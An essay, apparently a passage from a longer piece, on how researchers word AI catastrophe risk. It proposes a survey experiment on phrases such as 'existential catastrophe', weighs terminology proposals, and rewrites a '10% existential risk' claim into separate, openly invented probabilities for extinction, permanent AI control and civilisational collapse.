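Researchers could show everyone the sentence "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause ___ by 2100" and fill the gap at random with one of five phrases:

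- human extinction
- the end of the human race
- an existential catastrophe
- a permanent loss of human control
- human extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

The speaker, the number and the date would stay the same. Participants would then read short descriptions of possible futures and decide whether each would make the sentence true. In one future, everyone is dead. In another, 99% of people die and the survivors rebuild. In a third, people live comfortably under an AI that nobody can ever remove. Participants would also say how worried the sentence made them and whether they thought the speaker was being frank.

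If hardly anyone who read "an existential catastrophe" counted the comfortable life under AI as one, most people would be taking "existential" to mean "extinction", and philosophers who use it more broadly would be misleading them. If half of the readers counted it, the word would mean different things to different people, and writers would have to define it every time they used it. Giving some participants a one-sentence definition would show whether defining it works.

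The researchers would need about 1,600 people for each phrase, or 8,000 in all, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that.

### Five proposals

Without such an experiment, the arguments about wording rest mostly on logic and on examples of confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define existential catastrophe very broadly, still recommend saying "extinction" whenever one means extinction. This is good advice, and following it has no downside. Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans would have been less clear if he had called it an existential catastrophe.

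But "extinction" leaves out disempowerment. A researcher who mainly fears a permanent takeover can't use the word without either exaggerating the deaths or omitting most of what worries her. She could add "or similarly bad outcomes", as Marks did, but this may sound evasive, as if she wanted to avoid being proved wrong if nobody died. That could be damaging when many people already doubt the speaker's motives. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human deaths are trying to make their products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune. Naming the other outcomes would be better, for example "extinction or permanent rule by AI".

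Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction, which would suit readers who already understand the term that way. But extinction risk would then have two names, and people who wanted to discuss extinction and permanent dictatorship together would have to invent a new term, which newcomers would have to learn instead.

Experts could also use different definitions for different audiences. They could tell the public that existential risks are risks of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and define them by lost expected value among themselves. But people repeat numbers to new audiences much more readily than they repeat the definitions behind them. A journalist who found a 10% estimate in a philosophy paper would naturally explain it with the public definition, which doesn't cover a takeover in which civilisation prospers.

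Many of these problems disappear if writers name the outcome they have in mind, such as an AI takeover or a collapse without recovery. Harford's example of the planners at a large mainframe maker supports this. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been accurate and still not helped them decide what to build. Similarly, a government can't work out from a 10% chance of doom whether to prepare for a pandemic or to make sure it can still run the country without AI.

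A speaker may expect people to lose control of AI but not know what would follow. If she describes one possible outcome in detail, listeners may find it more believable than they should, or dismiss the whole warning because it seems far-fetched. She could avoid this by saying that she is confident people will lose control but doesn't know whether they would survive.

Campaigners have a different reason to be concrete, which is to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and communications, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found existential risk the weakest theme. They recommend talking about harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Talking about these harms may well be the best way to win support for regulation, but it can't replace a warning about extinction,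 because a person who hears only about jobs won't learn that the speaker thinks everyone might die.

A speaker who fears several outcomes can give each its own probability, as Christiano did in 2023. One objection is that this replaces one guess with three or four and makes them all look more exact than they are. Journalists may also quote whichever is most alarming. But combining the guesses hides which outcome they refer to without making them more reliable.

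Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides helping someone decide what to do. They may be making small talk, which he calls "cognitive snack food", seeking attention, or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well mainly by advertising the forecasts that came true.

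The words people use instead of numbers can be even vaguer. Coxon's "could" fits a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, and readers can't tell how large a risk Christiano means by "meaningful". Hubinger's "more than 10%" at least lets others say that they disagree and by how much. It seems more useful to say which outcome p(doom) refers to than to stop giving numbers altogether.

### A warning rewritten

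Suppose a researcher tells a reporter, "There is a 10% existential risk from AI." The listener doesn't know what would happen, by when, on what assumptions, or how sure the researcher is. The figures below are invented.

When the reporter asks, she says her estimate covers the period up to the end of 2050 and assumes that governments and companies carry on roughly as they do now. Stating this assumption matters because a warning is meant to change what people do. If governments respond by making AI much safer, the risk will fall, but her original estimate won't have been wrong. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2050, and most of her worry depends on that happening.

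| Outcome by the end of 2050 | If someone builds superintelligence | If nobody does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has killed everyone | 4% | About 0% | 2% |
| People are alive, but AI has permanent control | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| People are alive and free of AI control, but civilisation has collapsed for good | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Any of these | 18% | 2% | 10% |

The outcomes don't overlap, so she can add up their probabilities. If AI took control in 2040 and people died out in 2300, she would count this in the second row, because the loss of control would come before 2050 and the extinction after it. She would also have to define "permanent". For example, she might call a takeover permanent if people have less than a 1% chance of ever reversing it. That limit is a convention, but the reporter can see what it is.

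Her full statement might be:

"If governments and AI companies carry on roughly as they are, I think there's a 2% chance that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2050. There's a 6% chance that people will be alive but AI will have taken control for good, and a 2% chance that it will have caused a collapse that civilisation never recovers from. These are rough judgements, and new evidence could easily move my total from 10% to 3% or 25%."

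A reporter who had heard only the original sentence might have written that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, five times her actual estimate. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million deaths on average, while a 2% chance means 164 million. But if she had mentioned only extinction and given her 2% estimate, the reporter would have missed four-fifths of the risk she was worried about.

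The range from 3% to 25% shows how firmly she holds her view. It doesn't mean that the true answer must lie between those numbers. A colleague might also say 10% but add that nothing he is likely to learn in the next year would move him by more than one percentage point, in which case the two would disagree about how much anyone knows.

The statement is too long for a headline, so reporters will shorten it. She can prepare by putting each number beside its outcome: "I think there's a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, and a 6% chance that it will take permanent control of people who survive." This version leaves out the collapse, her assumption about governments and her uncertainty. But if an editor cuts it at the comma, her estimate of extinction will still be accurate.
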